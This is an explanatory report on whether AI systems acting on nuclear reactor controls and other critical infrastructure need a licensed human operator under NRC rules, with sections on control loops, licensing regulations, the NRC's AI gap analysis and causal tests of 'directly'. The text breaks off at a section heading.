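# Whether AI actions on critical infrastructure require a licensed human operator

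## How plants are operated through software, and who is allowed to operate them

Nuclear reactors, power grids, pipelines, water works and aircraft all run largely through software, and the law allows only individually authorised people to perform some of the tasks involved. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators. Grid dispatchers, pipeline controllers, water treatment operators and pilots work under licences, certificates or employers' checks of varying strictness. Regulators wrote most of these rules assuming that a person would operate the equipment with help from ordinary automation. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now diagnose faults and recommend responses, and engineers are experimenting with AI in automatic control. Which of these actions need a licensed human depends a good deal on what happens to a command before it reaches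 the machinery.

### From the screen to the valve

Take a tank of water in a power plant whose level should stay near 60 per cent. An operator in the control room (the person at the controls, as distinct from the company that owns the plant) types 60 into a field on a screen. That number is a setpoint, the target value that a controller works to hold. The controller is usually a small dedicated computer. A sensor on the tank sends it the actual level, say 55 per cent, and the controller subtracts the one from the other to get an error of 5. From the error it computes how far to open the inlet valve. The commonest recipe is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which adds up three responses to the error *e*:

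$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants to suit the tank. If only the first term is active and its constant is 2, an error of 5 opens the valve by a further 10 percentage points. An actuator, which is a motor or an air-driven piston, turns the valve. Water flows in, the level rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats while the controller is on.

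The operator never chose a valve position. Most controllers also have a manual mode, in which the operator does choose the position and the controller passes it on. So the same person can act on the same valve in two different ways from one screen.

The protection system is separate from normal control. It shuts the plant down or limits its operation when a measured value passes a fixed limit. In a reactor, that usually means dropping the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from a Norwegian research project on human operators and technology, Bye (2026) divides a plant into the same layers, with automatic controllers on the inside, a safety loop for emergency shutdown, and a wider loop that includes the people in the control room and in the field. Bye defines the control loop as the functions that "directly influence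 the plant state in real time", and counts the human operators as part of it. The nuclear industry has been wary of even conventional digital electronics in the safety loop, and Bye does not think that loop is ready for AI.

Like the tank's machinery, a reactor's control rods can move without a person operating them directly. Many pressurised-water reactors, the most common type in the United States, have a rod control system that can step the rods in or out automatically to hold the coolant at its target temperature. Each step changes the reactor's reactivity, which is how far the reactor is from a steady chain reaction. The person who switched the controller to automatic and who watches over it holds the licence. A rule that required a person to make every movement would outlaw equipment that plants have used for decades, so the need for a licensed operator cannot depend only on whether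 an action is automated. The difficulty starts when an AI sets the controller's target, replaces the controller, or advises the person in charge of it.

### Licences, certificates and qualifications

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Under the NRC's long-standing rules, a candidate for reactor operator must pass a written examination and an operating test, and have a medical examination by a physician. The licence names the person and the plant. It lasts six years, with regular retesting, and ends early if the holder leaves the company. The NRC can suspend or revoke it, and can take action against both the holder and the company. A regulator can also license a whole class of people without individual applications.

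A certificate is proof that someone has met a standard. The people who direct the high-voltage grid in North America earn theirs by passing an examination set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards. The companies that employ them are responsible for staffing these jobs with certified people. An American pilot's "certificate", however, is in substance a licence, because the government issues it, flying without it is illegal, and the pilot needs a separate medical certificate too.

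When an employer qualifies a worker, no outside examiner is involved. US pipeline companies must evaluate whether each worker can perform particular safety-related tasks and recognise and react to abnormal conditions, and they must keep records of the results. This qualification is more specific than a licence because it covers a particular task, but it relies on the employer's own judgement, and if that judgement proves wrong, the regulator turns first to the company.

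All of these requirements rest on some combination of competence (the person knows the plant and can run it), fitness (the person is healthy, rested and sober) and personal accountability (a named person has something to lose). Engineers can test a program's competence, in some cases far more exhaustively than an examiner can test a person's. Maintenance and cyber security are a rough counterpart to fitness. Software has no counterpart to personal accountability, because a program has no career that a regulator could take away. An argument that an AI is competent enough to act without a licensed human therefore addresses only part of what a reactor licence is for.

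### Three kinds of AI

"AI" covers systems that would sit at very different points between the operator's screen and the valve. One is a trained controller with a fixed input and a fixed output. Bye recounts an example from the NRC's 2024 regulatory conference, in which a machine-learning program controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry where a PID controller could not be used. Bye says it worked perfectly once trained. This is a second-hand report of one tank, and no reactor was involved, but it shows that such a program can fill the same role as a PID controller, taking in a level and putting out a valve command. Bye suggests that confinement would make such a program acceptable in a nuclear plant. This means limiting its inputs, outputs and range of action so that its worst possible effect is known whatever it computes. Engineers can then test it for its one intended use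 and rely on separate safety systems if it fails.

Another kind of AI makes recommendations and leaves the action to a person. Argonne National Laboratory has tested a diagnostic system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) explains faults and answers operators' questions about sensor readings. According to Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, it diagnosed a faulty sensor at a test facility for components of sodium-cooled reactors and explained the problem to the operators. The engineers took this as a demonstration that the system can be trusted to work in complex systems, but one faulty sensor is limited evidence for that. AI could also shape operators' decisions without recommending anything. Bye raises the possibility of using language models to filter alarms during a disturbance, when hundreds may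 sound together, and operators often use the pattern of alarms to understand the state of the plant.

Developers build a language-model agent by giving a language model a goal and a list of software tools, each with a description of what it does. The model produces structured text that names a tool and the values to use, an ordinary program carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as text, which it uses to produce its next request. One tool might search an archive, and another, if somebody connected it, might write a new setpoint to a controller. An engineer can see from the wiring diagram what a trained controller can affect, but an agent's reach depends on its list of tools and permissions, which a plant could extend without changing the model. Bye also holds that regulators will have to treat language models differently from trained controllers, because engineers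 can to some extent check that a trained controller gives the same output for the same input, while a language model may produce made-up information.

### What AI does in US reactors now

AI at US nuclear plants mostly reads documents. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces the report at length. The report centres on two suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, whose language models, in the magazine's words, "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Nuclearn claims more than 65 US partners. Its tools help plants search their records, file paperwork with the federal government and find out how similar problems were solved in the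 past.

Atomic Canyon (2026) announced on 18 August that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American nuclear fleet, after six months of pilots. The company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. NIVA answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, with citations. It also searches records of past events at plants by meaning and context as well as by keyword. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that NIVA's retrieval models were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, and that the company's software was installed at California's Diablo Canyon plant in November 2024.

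In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says the purpose is to help workers do more, and never to replace them. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese news item on the *IEEE Spectrum* report, adds that he expects AI to stay out of decisions about plant operations in both the short and long term because of regulation and risk. His customers would also want to hear this, since he is selling to a very cautious industry.

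AI at nuclear plants mostly does clerical work, but some products already inform staff about the equipment and the operation of the reactor. On 30 July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with operator logs, procedures and maintenance records to help staff diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms in real time. The company says that the product is live at several plants and has significantly improved response time, but the announcement gives no figures. Constellation and Southern Nuclear, two large reactor operating companies, have worked with Blue Wave AI Labs on software for boiling-water reactors that forecasts thermal limits, the caps on how hard a reactor may work its fuel. ANS's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* reports that the work won an international prize for 2025.

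NIVA may be moving in this direction. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting function, with a pilot planned for later in 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides for an NRC symposium, describes the function's output as AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. A plan for a degraded pump is much closer to an instruction than a search result is. The slides also list the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside data and tools, as part of the proposed architecture. The use cases in the slides concern documents and troubleshooting plans, and none involves sending commands to a plant. The example still supports Bye's point that regulatory concern depends on how the software is used. Bye sees no such concern when engineers away from the control room search past events for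 ways to improve the plant. But if a plant used the same search software to give live advice to control-room operators, or to remote experts able to alter the process, Bye would treat it like any other advisory system inside the control loop.

Experiments have gone further than any commercial plant. PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, dates from 1962 and produces no electricity. It has had fully digital safety and control systems since 2019. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers there adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the United States. According to SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'*, an automated system in the July 2026 experiment moved an additional control device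 at the reactor over a cloud connection, and the researchers could refine that system with an AI model that simulated the reactor's behaviour. AI helped to tune the automation but did not decide what the reactor should do. Stylianos Chatzidakis, one of the reactor's directors, imagines staff in a single control room monitoring several reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away.

The federal government has larger plans. Idaho National Laboratory is working with the chip maker Nvidia on PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) describes as a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in December 2025, speakers including a US Department of Energy official described a future in which AI designs, builds and runs nuclear plants, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. These are intentions, and they go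 far beyond a document search tool, but they are why the licensing question has become practical.

The NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence (AI)" with "Super Intelligence (SI)" in its publications, following an executive order of 29 September 2026. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the web page that explains the change, equates the two terms, and some NRC pages still use the old one. The new term applies regardless of capability, so it includes a program that searches maintenance records.

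### Three cases

Suppose a reactor's power needs to rise by 2 per cent. At one plant, an AI sends the signal that withdraws a control rod. At a second, an AI raises the power setpoint, and the existing controller withdraws the rod. At a third, an AI tells a licensed operator which button to press, and the operator presses it. In all three cases, the rod moves the same distance and the reactor reaches the same power.

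US reactor law defines a reactor's controls as mechanisms that "directly" affect its reactivity or power level when manipulated. Under that wording, an AI that moves a control rod seems to be the clearest case of something reserved for a licensed person. An AI that changes a setpoint acts less directly, because a controller then moves the rod. But an ordinary controller pursues any target it receives within its programmed limits, whether or not the target is wise, so the extra step may add very little protection. If the AI only recommends an action and a trained operator must press a button to carry it out, the operator is free to refuse, which on paper settles the matter. That safeguard is weaker if the operator has ten seconds to respond and has found the previous thousand recommendations to be correct.

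Someone has to decide which of these AIs counts as operating the reactor. The test could be how directly the AI's action reaches the equipment, what could stop it before it gets there, who actually made the decision, or how much damage a wrong decision could do. These tests do not always give the same answer.

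## What US reactor law means by controls and manipulation

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines an operator as any individual who manipulates the controls of a nuclear facility. Section 107 requires the federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to set uniform conditions for licensing individuals as operators, decide what qualifications they need and issue their licences. Congress did not define "controls" or "manipulates". The NRC has since defined "controls" but left "manipulation" to its ordinary meaning.

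The NRC's rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 50 binds the company that holds the plant's licence, and Part 55 deals with the people who run the reactor. Companies building new plants can use Part 53, which the NRC finalized in March 2026, instead of Part 50.

### The ban on unlicensed manipulation

eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the government's online text of Part 50, defines a reactor's controls in section 50.2 as "apparatus and mechanisms" whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor". Section 55.4 has the same definition. One example is the switch that drives the control rods.

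Section 50.54(i) prohibits a company, with a few exceptions, from letting "anyone" manipulate a facility's controls without an operator's or senior operator's licence. An archived NRC page from January 2009 has the same text, so the wording is older than the language models now on sale to nuclear plants. The duty falls on the company, so if an unlicensed engineer moves a rod with the company's permission, the company has broken a condition of its own licence. Part 55 also applies to the engineer, because section 55.3 requires a licence of anyone who performs an operator's function.

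Part 55 also defines an operator differently from the Act. According to eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, an operator is an individual who holds a licence to manipulate a control. Under the Act, anyone who manipulates the controls is an operator, with or without a licence. A visitor who pulled the rod-control lever would therefore be an operator under the Act but not under Part 55. A program that did the same would fall outside the Act's definition only because a program is not an individual, or because what a program does is not manipulation.

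The exceptions in section 55.13 cover students at research reactors, trainees in an approved programme, and people who load or unload fuel. In each case a licensed person must be present and directing the work, and for fuel it must be a senior operator. Part 53 has a similar exemption for trainees, in eCFR's *General exemptions*. The NRC would not have needed these exemptions if supervision alone made an unlicensed person's actions lawful. Without them, a company would be in breach if a trainee moved a rod under a licensed operator's supervision. So if the ban applies to AI at all, a licensed operator's supervision would not make it lawful for a company to let an AI move rods.

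eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* limits an operator's licence to one facility and to the controls named in the licence. An operator therefore has no authority to use the controls at another plant, or a new control at their own plant that the licence does not cover.

### Equipment that can affect the reactor without being a control

Many pieces of equipment can change a reactor's power without being one of its controls. In a pressurised-water reactor, for example, opening a steam valve can raise the power without anyone moving a control rod. The extra steam drawn for the turbine takes more heat out of the cooling water. The water returns to the core cooler and denser, so it slows neutrons more effectively, and slower neutrons cause more fissions. Reactivity rises, and power increases until it matches the demand for steam.

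Section 50.54(j) covers equipment such as the steam valve: apparatus, other than controls, that "may affect the reactivity or power level of a reactor". An unlicensed person may operate it, but only with "the knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. A person who operates a control, by contrast, must personally hold a licence.

In *Licensing Challenges Associated with Autonomous Control*, Belles and Muhlheim (2018) of Oak Ridge National Laboratory considered a factory that takes its heat from a reactor next door. They concluded that the licensed operator must consent before the factory changes its steam demand in a way likely to alter the reactor's power. They expected this to require much closer communication between the two businesses than is normal in industry.

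The word "beforehand" comes from Belles and Muhlheim's interpretation. The regulation doesn't specify when the operator must consent or in how much detail. Suppose an AI adjusts the feedwater system, which supplies the water that becomes steam, every 30 seconds to save fuel, or 1,440 times in a 12-hour shift. If each adjustment needs its own consent, the AI would be impractical to use. If the operator can consent once at the start of the shift, they agree to 1,440 adjustments without knowing what most of them will be. A conventional controller raises the same problem to a lesser degree, because the operator at least knows the formula it will follow.

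Section 50.2 defines controls separately for nuclear facilities that are not reactors, such as a plant that reprocesses used fuel. At these facilities, controls are apparatus whose manipulation "could affect" the chemical, physical, metallurgical or nuclear process in a way that affects protection against radiation. "Could affect" is much wider than the reactor definition's "directly affects", because a possible effect is enough, even one that would occur through several intermediate steps. The definition is narrower in another way, because the effect must matter for radiation safety, whereas a reactor's control rod is a control even when moving it does no harm.

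The NRC in effect applies a test of possible harm to reprocessing plants and a test of directness to reactors. For example, an AI might change the target temperature of a tank, after which an ordinary controller opens a valve. At a reprocessing plant, the AI has manipulated the controls if a wrong temperature could weaken protection against radiation. At a reactor, it has done so only if the action directly affects reactivity or power. If it affects them only indirectly, the action falls into the consent tier.

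The NRC does not strictly follow its own definition of controls. The rule on the operating test for new operators, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, requires candidates to be able to work "controls associated with plant equipment that could affect reactivity" or release radioactive material. Here a control is more or less any switch that works a piece of equipment, so the switch for an auxiliary pump can be a control in the test but "other apparatus" under section 50.54(j).

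### Who has to be there, and who may give orders

Three further paragraphs of section 50.54 cover the people in the control room. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator or senior operator to be at the controls whenever the facility is operating. A senior operator holds a higher licence and may also direct other operators. Paragraph (l) requires anyone the company designates to direct licensed operators to hold that higher licence. Paragraph (m) sets minimum numbers for each shift. A site with one reactor needs two senior operators and two operators while the reactor is running. A site with three running reactors and three control rooms needs four senior operators and six operators. A senior operator with no other duties at the time must directly supervise any alteration of the core.

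Under these rules, a company cannot use AI to run an existing plant with no operators in the control room, however well the AI performs, unless the NRC grants an exemption. Belles and Muhlheim describe how NuScale, a developer of small reactors, planned to ask for an exemption from the numbers in paragraph (m). NuScale wanted to use fewer operators but did not propose to eliminate them. Its reasons included passive safety systems, which work without pumps or operator action, and the ample time operators would have to respond.

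But the presence rule requires a licensed operator to be at the controls without specifying how much the operator must do. A licensed operator who watched a program run the reactor for a whole shift would satisfy the wording of paragraph (k).

Paragraph (l) bears on AI that only gives advice, such as the AI in the earlier example that tells a licensed operator which button to press. A human colleague who gave the same instruction, and whom the company had put in charge of the operator, would need a senior operator's licence. The AI does not need one as long as its output is only information that the operator is really free to ignore. If the company's procedures oblige operators to carry out whatever the AI recommends, the company has given software the directing role that paragraph (l) reserves for senior operators. This arrangement would not violate paragraph (i), since a licensed person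 would still be pressing every button.

### From consent to monitoring in Part 53

Part 53 keeps the core of this scheme. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* repeats the definition of controls, including "directly affects". Section 53.740(c) repeats the ban, and adds generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs), who hold a licence as members of a class, to the people who may manipulate the controls at plants whose safety does not depend on operators' actions. (In May 2026 the NRC proposed yet another framework, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026).)

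The second tier changes more. Under section 53.740(e) of eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, apparatus, other than controls, that may affect reactivity or power may be manipulated "only while plant conditions are being monitored" by a licensed individual. The new wording omits the requirement of knowledge and consent and the phrase "present at the controls".

| | Part 50, section 50.54(j) | Part 53, section 53.740(e) |
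|---|---|---|
| Equipment covered | Apparatus other than controls that may affect reactivity or power | The same |
| What the licensed person must do | Know about the action and consent to it | Monitor plant conditions |
| Where the licensed person must be | At the controls | Not specified in this paragraph |

An operator who must consent to an action has to know about it beforehand and can refuse it, whereas one who only monitors may not learn of it until the power level moves. For the AI that adjusts the feedwater every 30 seconds, somebody applying Part 50 has to decide what counts as consent to 1,440 adjustments. Under Part 53 that question does not arise, because the AI may carry on as long as a licensed individual is watching the plant. The monitor must be an individual, so a company could not meet the requirement by having one program watch another. The monitoring requirement does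 not apply during load following, when the plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals.

Part 53 also defines an auxiliary operator, who needs no licence, as someone who operates components of the plant but neither manipulates controls nor directs their manipulation. A person who gives orders about the controls therefore falls outside this unlicensed category, even without touching them. Under section 53.740(h), a company may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency to protect the public, but a suitably qualified person must approve the departure first. While there is fuel in the reactor, that person must be a senior operator or a GLRO. Because this rule governs the decision to depart, it applies whether a person or a program then moves the equipment.

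Section 53.740 replaces the fixed staffing table with a staffing plan that the company writes and the NRC approves. A company that wants to rely heavily on automation can therefore argue for a smaller crew in its licence application, instead of requesting an exemption from a number set with older plants in mind.

### When a program moves the rod

Suppose a program withdraws a control rod while nobody touches anything. Section 50.54(i) bans manipulation of the controls by "anyone" without a licence, and Part 55 applies to "any individual who manipulates the controls". These words can be read in at least three ways. The company may have broken the ban, because something without a licence has manipulated the controls. The program may fall outside the ban, because "anyone" covers only people. Or the program may be part of the controls, in which case whoever manipulated the program needs the licence.

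If every rod movement by a machine broke the ban, no US power reactor could operate lawfully. Another NRC rule, which Belles and Muhlheim quote, requires companies to choose their safety settings so that "automatic protective action will correct the abnormal situation" before the plant passes a safety limit. The NRC can hardly have required automatic shutdown, which normally drops the rods, in one section and banned it in another. The definition of controls doesn't distinguish between raising and lowering power, so it is hard to treat shutdown as a special case because it only lowers power. That exception also wouldn't cover automatic rod control, which moves the rods both ways.

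A literal reader would more likely conclude that the ban does not apply to programs. Part 50 defines "person" to include corporations and government agencies, but the NRC made Part 55 apply to individuals even though it had that broader term available. The wording is not perfectly consistent, since section 55.3 requires a "person" to have a licence, but a licence that depends on a medical examination every two years is plainly meant for human beings.

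But that reading has strange consequences that the NRC probably did not intend. A company could let an AI make every control rod movement without triggering paragraph (i), as long as a licensed operator was present to satisfy paragraph (k). Paragraph (j) does not mention "anyone". Under it, other apparatus "shall be manipulated only with the knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator, whether a person or a program manipulates it. Read literally, the two paragraphs would require an operator's consent before a program adjusted a feedwater pump, but would require nothing before the same program pulled out a control rod.

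Treating the program as part of the controls avoids both problems and fits how plants already use automatic rod control. The controller is apparatus that a licensed operator manipulates by choosing the mode and the target. The rods then move because of what the operator did, so no unlicensed person has manipulated the controls.

Belles and Muhlheim give this view some support. They say automatic control helps the operator keep the plant within its limits, and they describe the supervisory control system of a present-day reactor as "an extension of the human operator". They also treat automatic shutdown as an exception and hold that licensed operators must be fully aware of any other manipulation of the controls. This suggests they thought a machine could manipulate controls, provided the operator was aware of it. However, they do not discuss automatic rod control by name, and they wrote for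 the Department of Energy, so their paper is evidence of how nuclear engineers understand the rules but has no legal authority.

If an AI is part of the controls, the licence requirement applies to the people who instruct it. Someone who types a new power target into the AI has manipulated the controls and so needs a licence, even if they are in another city. The requirement would also cover a data scientist at the company's headquarters who changed the AI's goal while the reactor was running. It would be harder to apply to a supplier who retrained the model overnight. Although retraining may well change how the rods move, it looks more like modifying the plant, which section 50.59 governs, than operating it.

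The approach works best when the person's instruction largely determines what the machine does. Belles and Muhlheim distinguish automated control, in which a reactor responds according to fixed setpoints, from autonomous control, in which it can act independently on the basis of many inputs and trends. When an operator sets a temperature, an automated system moves the rods to achieve it. But an autonomous system may have had no human input since someone switched it on at six in the morning. Saying that this person manipulated the rods at three in the afternoon stretches the meaning of "manipulated" considerably. Belles and Muhlheim wrote in 2018 that no operating nuclear power plant had a high level of autonomous control. They expected that designers who wanted it would have to prove large safety margins, and they left the problem of knowledge and consent for others to explore in detail.

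NRC staff cannot settle the choice between these readings in conversation. Under section 55.6, an interpretation of Part 55 binds the Commission only if its General Counsel has put it in writing or the Commission has specifically authorised it in writing. The section expires on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it. The Commission can also grant exemptions from Part 55 where the law allows, but not from the Atomic Energy Act, which, like the regulations, uses the word "individual".

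### What the NRC found when it looked for gaps

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, carried out the analysis, and the NRC published it in October 2024. The NRC says the analysis covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and in its summary calls the existing framework "generally sufficient". A regulatory guide describes a method NRC staff will accept for complying with a regulation. Companies may use another method if they can justify it.

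Nuclear Engineering International describes the method in more detail. The researchers started with the guides, which are often more detailed than the regulations. They asked whether a company could use AI within the scope of each guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave adequate help in evaluating the AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, then searched the regulations for the same kinds of conflict. This order makes sense for finding practical obstacles, but it could miss a rule that reserves an act for a person if the guides on the same subject had no gap.

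The researchers sorted the gaps into eight categories, of which "implied manual actions" bears most on operators. Many guides mention an operator or technician performing a task. Their writers assumed that a person would do the work and weren't trying to exclude machines, but an AI that did it instead could conflict with the guide. Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting form a separate category with the same problem, and it contains more guides than any other. A third category, radiation safety support, comes closer to licensing. Its guides imply that only certified professionals may perform certain tasks, because the NRC's own requirements imply the same.

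Two categories concern plants where AI has taken over part of the operators' work. The researchers could not tell whether operators should still train on equipment that an AI normally runs, or whether the AI should have a switch for handing control back to a person. They also noted that if a plant ran with nobody in the control room, the rules on breathable air and low radiation there might need to shift towards protecting equipment. The remaining, more technical categories cover special computations, testing before a plant starts up, and software for safety-related uses.

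The general conclusion was that conflicts were most likely where a regulation explicitly or implicitly involves human action. Most regulations require only that an action be completed and do not specify a role for people, which is reassuring for most uses of AI. Paragraphs (i) to (m) of section 50.54, however, explicitly specify a role for people. NRC staff can revise a guide that merely assumes a human technician, but the Commission would have to amend section 50.54(i) through public notice and comment, and Congress would have to change who counts as an operator under the Act.

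NRC staff have drawn an optimistic conclusion from the analysis. Matt Dennis, the data scientist who leads work on the agency's AI plan, calls the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence" in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He adds that matters become more nuanced when a company has to show that an AI's workings are explainable enough to meet the regulatory standard. His caveat is about proving that an AI is safe, not about whether it may do an operator's job. A company could satisfy the NRC on safety and still not know how section 50.54(i) applied to its product.

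The NRC then set up a working group to decide what to do about the gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported that the group had considered nine options. The group preferred forms of guidance, from an internal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. New rulemaking and leaving everything as it is were among the less desirable options. Dennis also acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and NRC reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. Guidance can help with that, but it cannot lift a ban in the regulations, although it could explain how staff intend to apply the ban to automatic equipment.

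Critics think the NRC is being complacent. In *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece in Fierce Network, the communications analyst Steve Saunders objects that the agency calls its existing rules sufficient while admitting it has written none for AI. He counts four US reactors, two of them owned by Constellation, that use AI in live operation for purposes such as predicting maintenance needs and monitoring core temperatures. He also quotes an unnamed former head of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, who called it "dangerous" to be unconcerned about unregulated AI in nuclear plants.

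The position Saunders attacks is not contradictory, because a general rule can cover a technology its drafters never imagined, as a speed limit covers electric cars. His evidence about AI operating reactor controls is also thin, since none of the uses he lists for Constellation involves an AI moving a control. But a general rule is sufficient only if people can tell how it applies to a new case. They can tell how the regulations apply to a program that searches documents, but not to one that moves control rods, because the regulations refer to an "individual" and don't state what follows when there isn't one.

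### The overhaul proposed in July 2026

The NRC has had a chance to supply that statement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and on 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a package of changes to reactor licensing. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* puts the package at 553 pages and 17 measures, on subjects from the legal meaning of "construction" to emergency planning.

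The summary of principal changes in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists no changes to the definition of controls, the ban on unlicensed manipulation, the consent rule or the staffing of control rooms. The package would add definitions to section 50.2, but the ones in the summary concern the kinds of accident that a plant's designers must consider. The eight parts that the NRC proposes to amend do not include Part 55, which covers operators' licences.

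A proposed new section, 50.220, might still affect operators indirectly. It would let companies propose alternatives to existing prescriptive requirements, using acceptance criteria based on risk or performance. A company could try to argue that the staffing table in section 50.54(m) is such a requirement, and offer evidence that a smaller crew with better automation would be as safe. The same argument would be much harder to make about section 50.54(i), which is a prohibition and contains no criterion for a company to replace.

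The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters in July that he expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the agency has completed a separate, smaller measure, which lets applicants reuse safety data from government reactor projects. The agency called that measure the first major change to its reactor regulations under the president's order, which implies that the larger package was not yet final at the time.

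## What "directly" can mean: five tests of causal directness

When an operator turns the switch to withdraw a control rod in a typical pressurised-water reactor, the switch closes an electrical contact. Circuits in a separate cabinet then send current through a set of magnetic coils in a fixed order, and the coils grip the rod's drive shaft and lift it one step. A little of the rod leaves the core, so the rod absorbs fewer neutrons and reactivity rises. If "directly" meant "with nothing in between", nothing in a control room would directly affect reactivity, and a reactor would have no controls under the NRC's definition.

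So "directly" must mean that nothing of some particular kind comes between an action and its effect, and the NRC's definition leaves open which kind. The modern theory of causation shows what a fuller definition would have to specify. The law on responsibility for harm provides one way to specify this, and engineers and regulators could choose others.

### Holding the middle fixed

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes the total effect of one variable on another from its direct effect. To find the total effect of X on Y, an experimenter sets X and lets everything else respond. To find the direct effect, the experimenter sets X while holding the other variables in the analysis fixed, which blocks every route from X to Y except the immediate one. Pearl, a computer scientist, writes the controlled direct effect as

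$$CDE_z(x, x^*; Y, u) = Y_{xz}(u) - Y_{x^*z}(u)$$

Here *u* is the particular situation, *x\** is the old value of X, *x* is the new value, and *z* is the value at which the experimenter holds the other variables. The first term on the right is the value Y would take if someone set X to *x* and the others to *z*. The second is the value Y would take with X left at *x\** and the others still at *z*.

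Let X be the rod switch, Z the position of the rod and Y the reactivity, measured in pcm (hundred-thousandths). Suppose one step of withdrawal adds 10 pcm. If the operator turns the switch by one step and the rod is free to move, the total effect is 10 pcm. If someone clamps the rod, at any position, turning the switch doesn't change the reactivity. The controlled direct effect is therefore zero, and the switch affects reactivity only through the rod. But if the analyst had left the rod's position out of the model, there would have been nothing to clamp, and the same switch in the same plant would have had a direct effect of 10 pcm.

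The philosopher James Woodward builds this dependence into his definition of a direct cause. As Eberhardt quotes it, X is a direct cause of Y "with respect to some variable set" if a possible intervention on X would change Y while further interventions held everything else in the set fixed. An intervention on X must affect Y only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with an ineffective drug: patients who take it recover faster because of the placebo effect. The experimenter has changed whether they take the drug, but has also affected their recovery by another route.

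The result can also depend on the level at which the experimenter holds the middle variable. In Pearl's main example, a drug gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only when she is on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug does nothing if her doctor holds her aspirin at zero, the amount she would take without the drug, but it works if the doctor holds the aspirin at an effective dose. Pearl calls the drug's effect in the first case, which is zero, the natural direct effect, because the aspirin is held at the amount she would have taken untreated. Similarly, an engineer who tests an AI's rod commands with a limiter switched on learns little about their effect with the limiter off.

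Courts have dealt with this by specifying what to hold fixed. Pearl quotes a US appeals court in a 1996 employment case, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Race might still affect hiring through qualifications, but the court's test excludes that indirect effect. Reactor law has no equivalent instruction, so anyone applying its definition of controls has to choose what to hold fixed.

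The theory also can't distinguish a careful operator from a careless one. Let X be an AI's advice, Z the operator's button and Y the rod. If the button stays unpressed, the advice makes no difference to the rod, so it has no direct effect in this model. This is true whether the operator considers the advice for an hour or presses the button out of habit. A regulator needs a further rule to decide which intermediaries matter.

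### The last physical link

A regulator could call an action direct if it commands the equipment whose own movement changes reactivity, with no other controller in between. In Woodward's terms, the variable set would include controllers and major equipment but leave out coils, contacts and wiring. An AI that signals the rod drive would act directly, but one that raises the power setpoint would not, because a controller calculates the signal to the drive.

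This rule is the easiest to enforce because an inspector can apply it with a wiring diagram, without knowing what anyone was thinking. It is also close to the ordinary meaning of a definition that refers to apparatus and mechanisms.

The rule is also easy to evade. A company could insert a small program that copies every command from the AI to the rod drive. The AI would no longer be the last link, but the rods would move exactly as before. The rule also gives an odd result for existing plant equipment. The automatic rod controller is the last link before the drive, so under the rule it controls the reactor directly, while the operator who chose its target does not.

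### No independent decision in between

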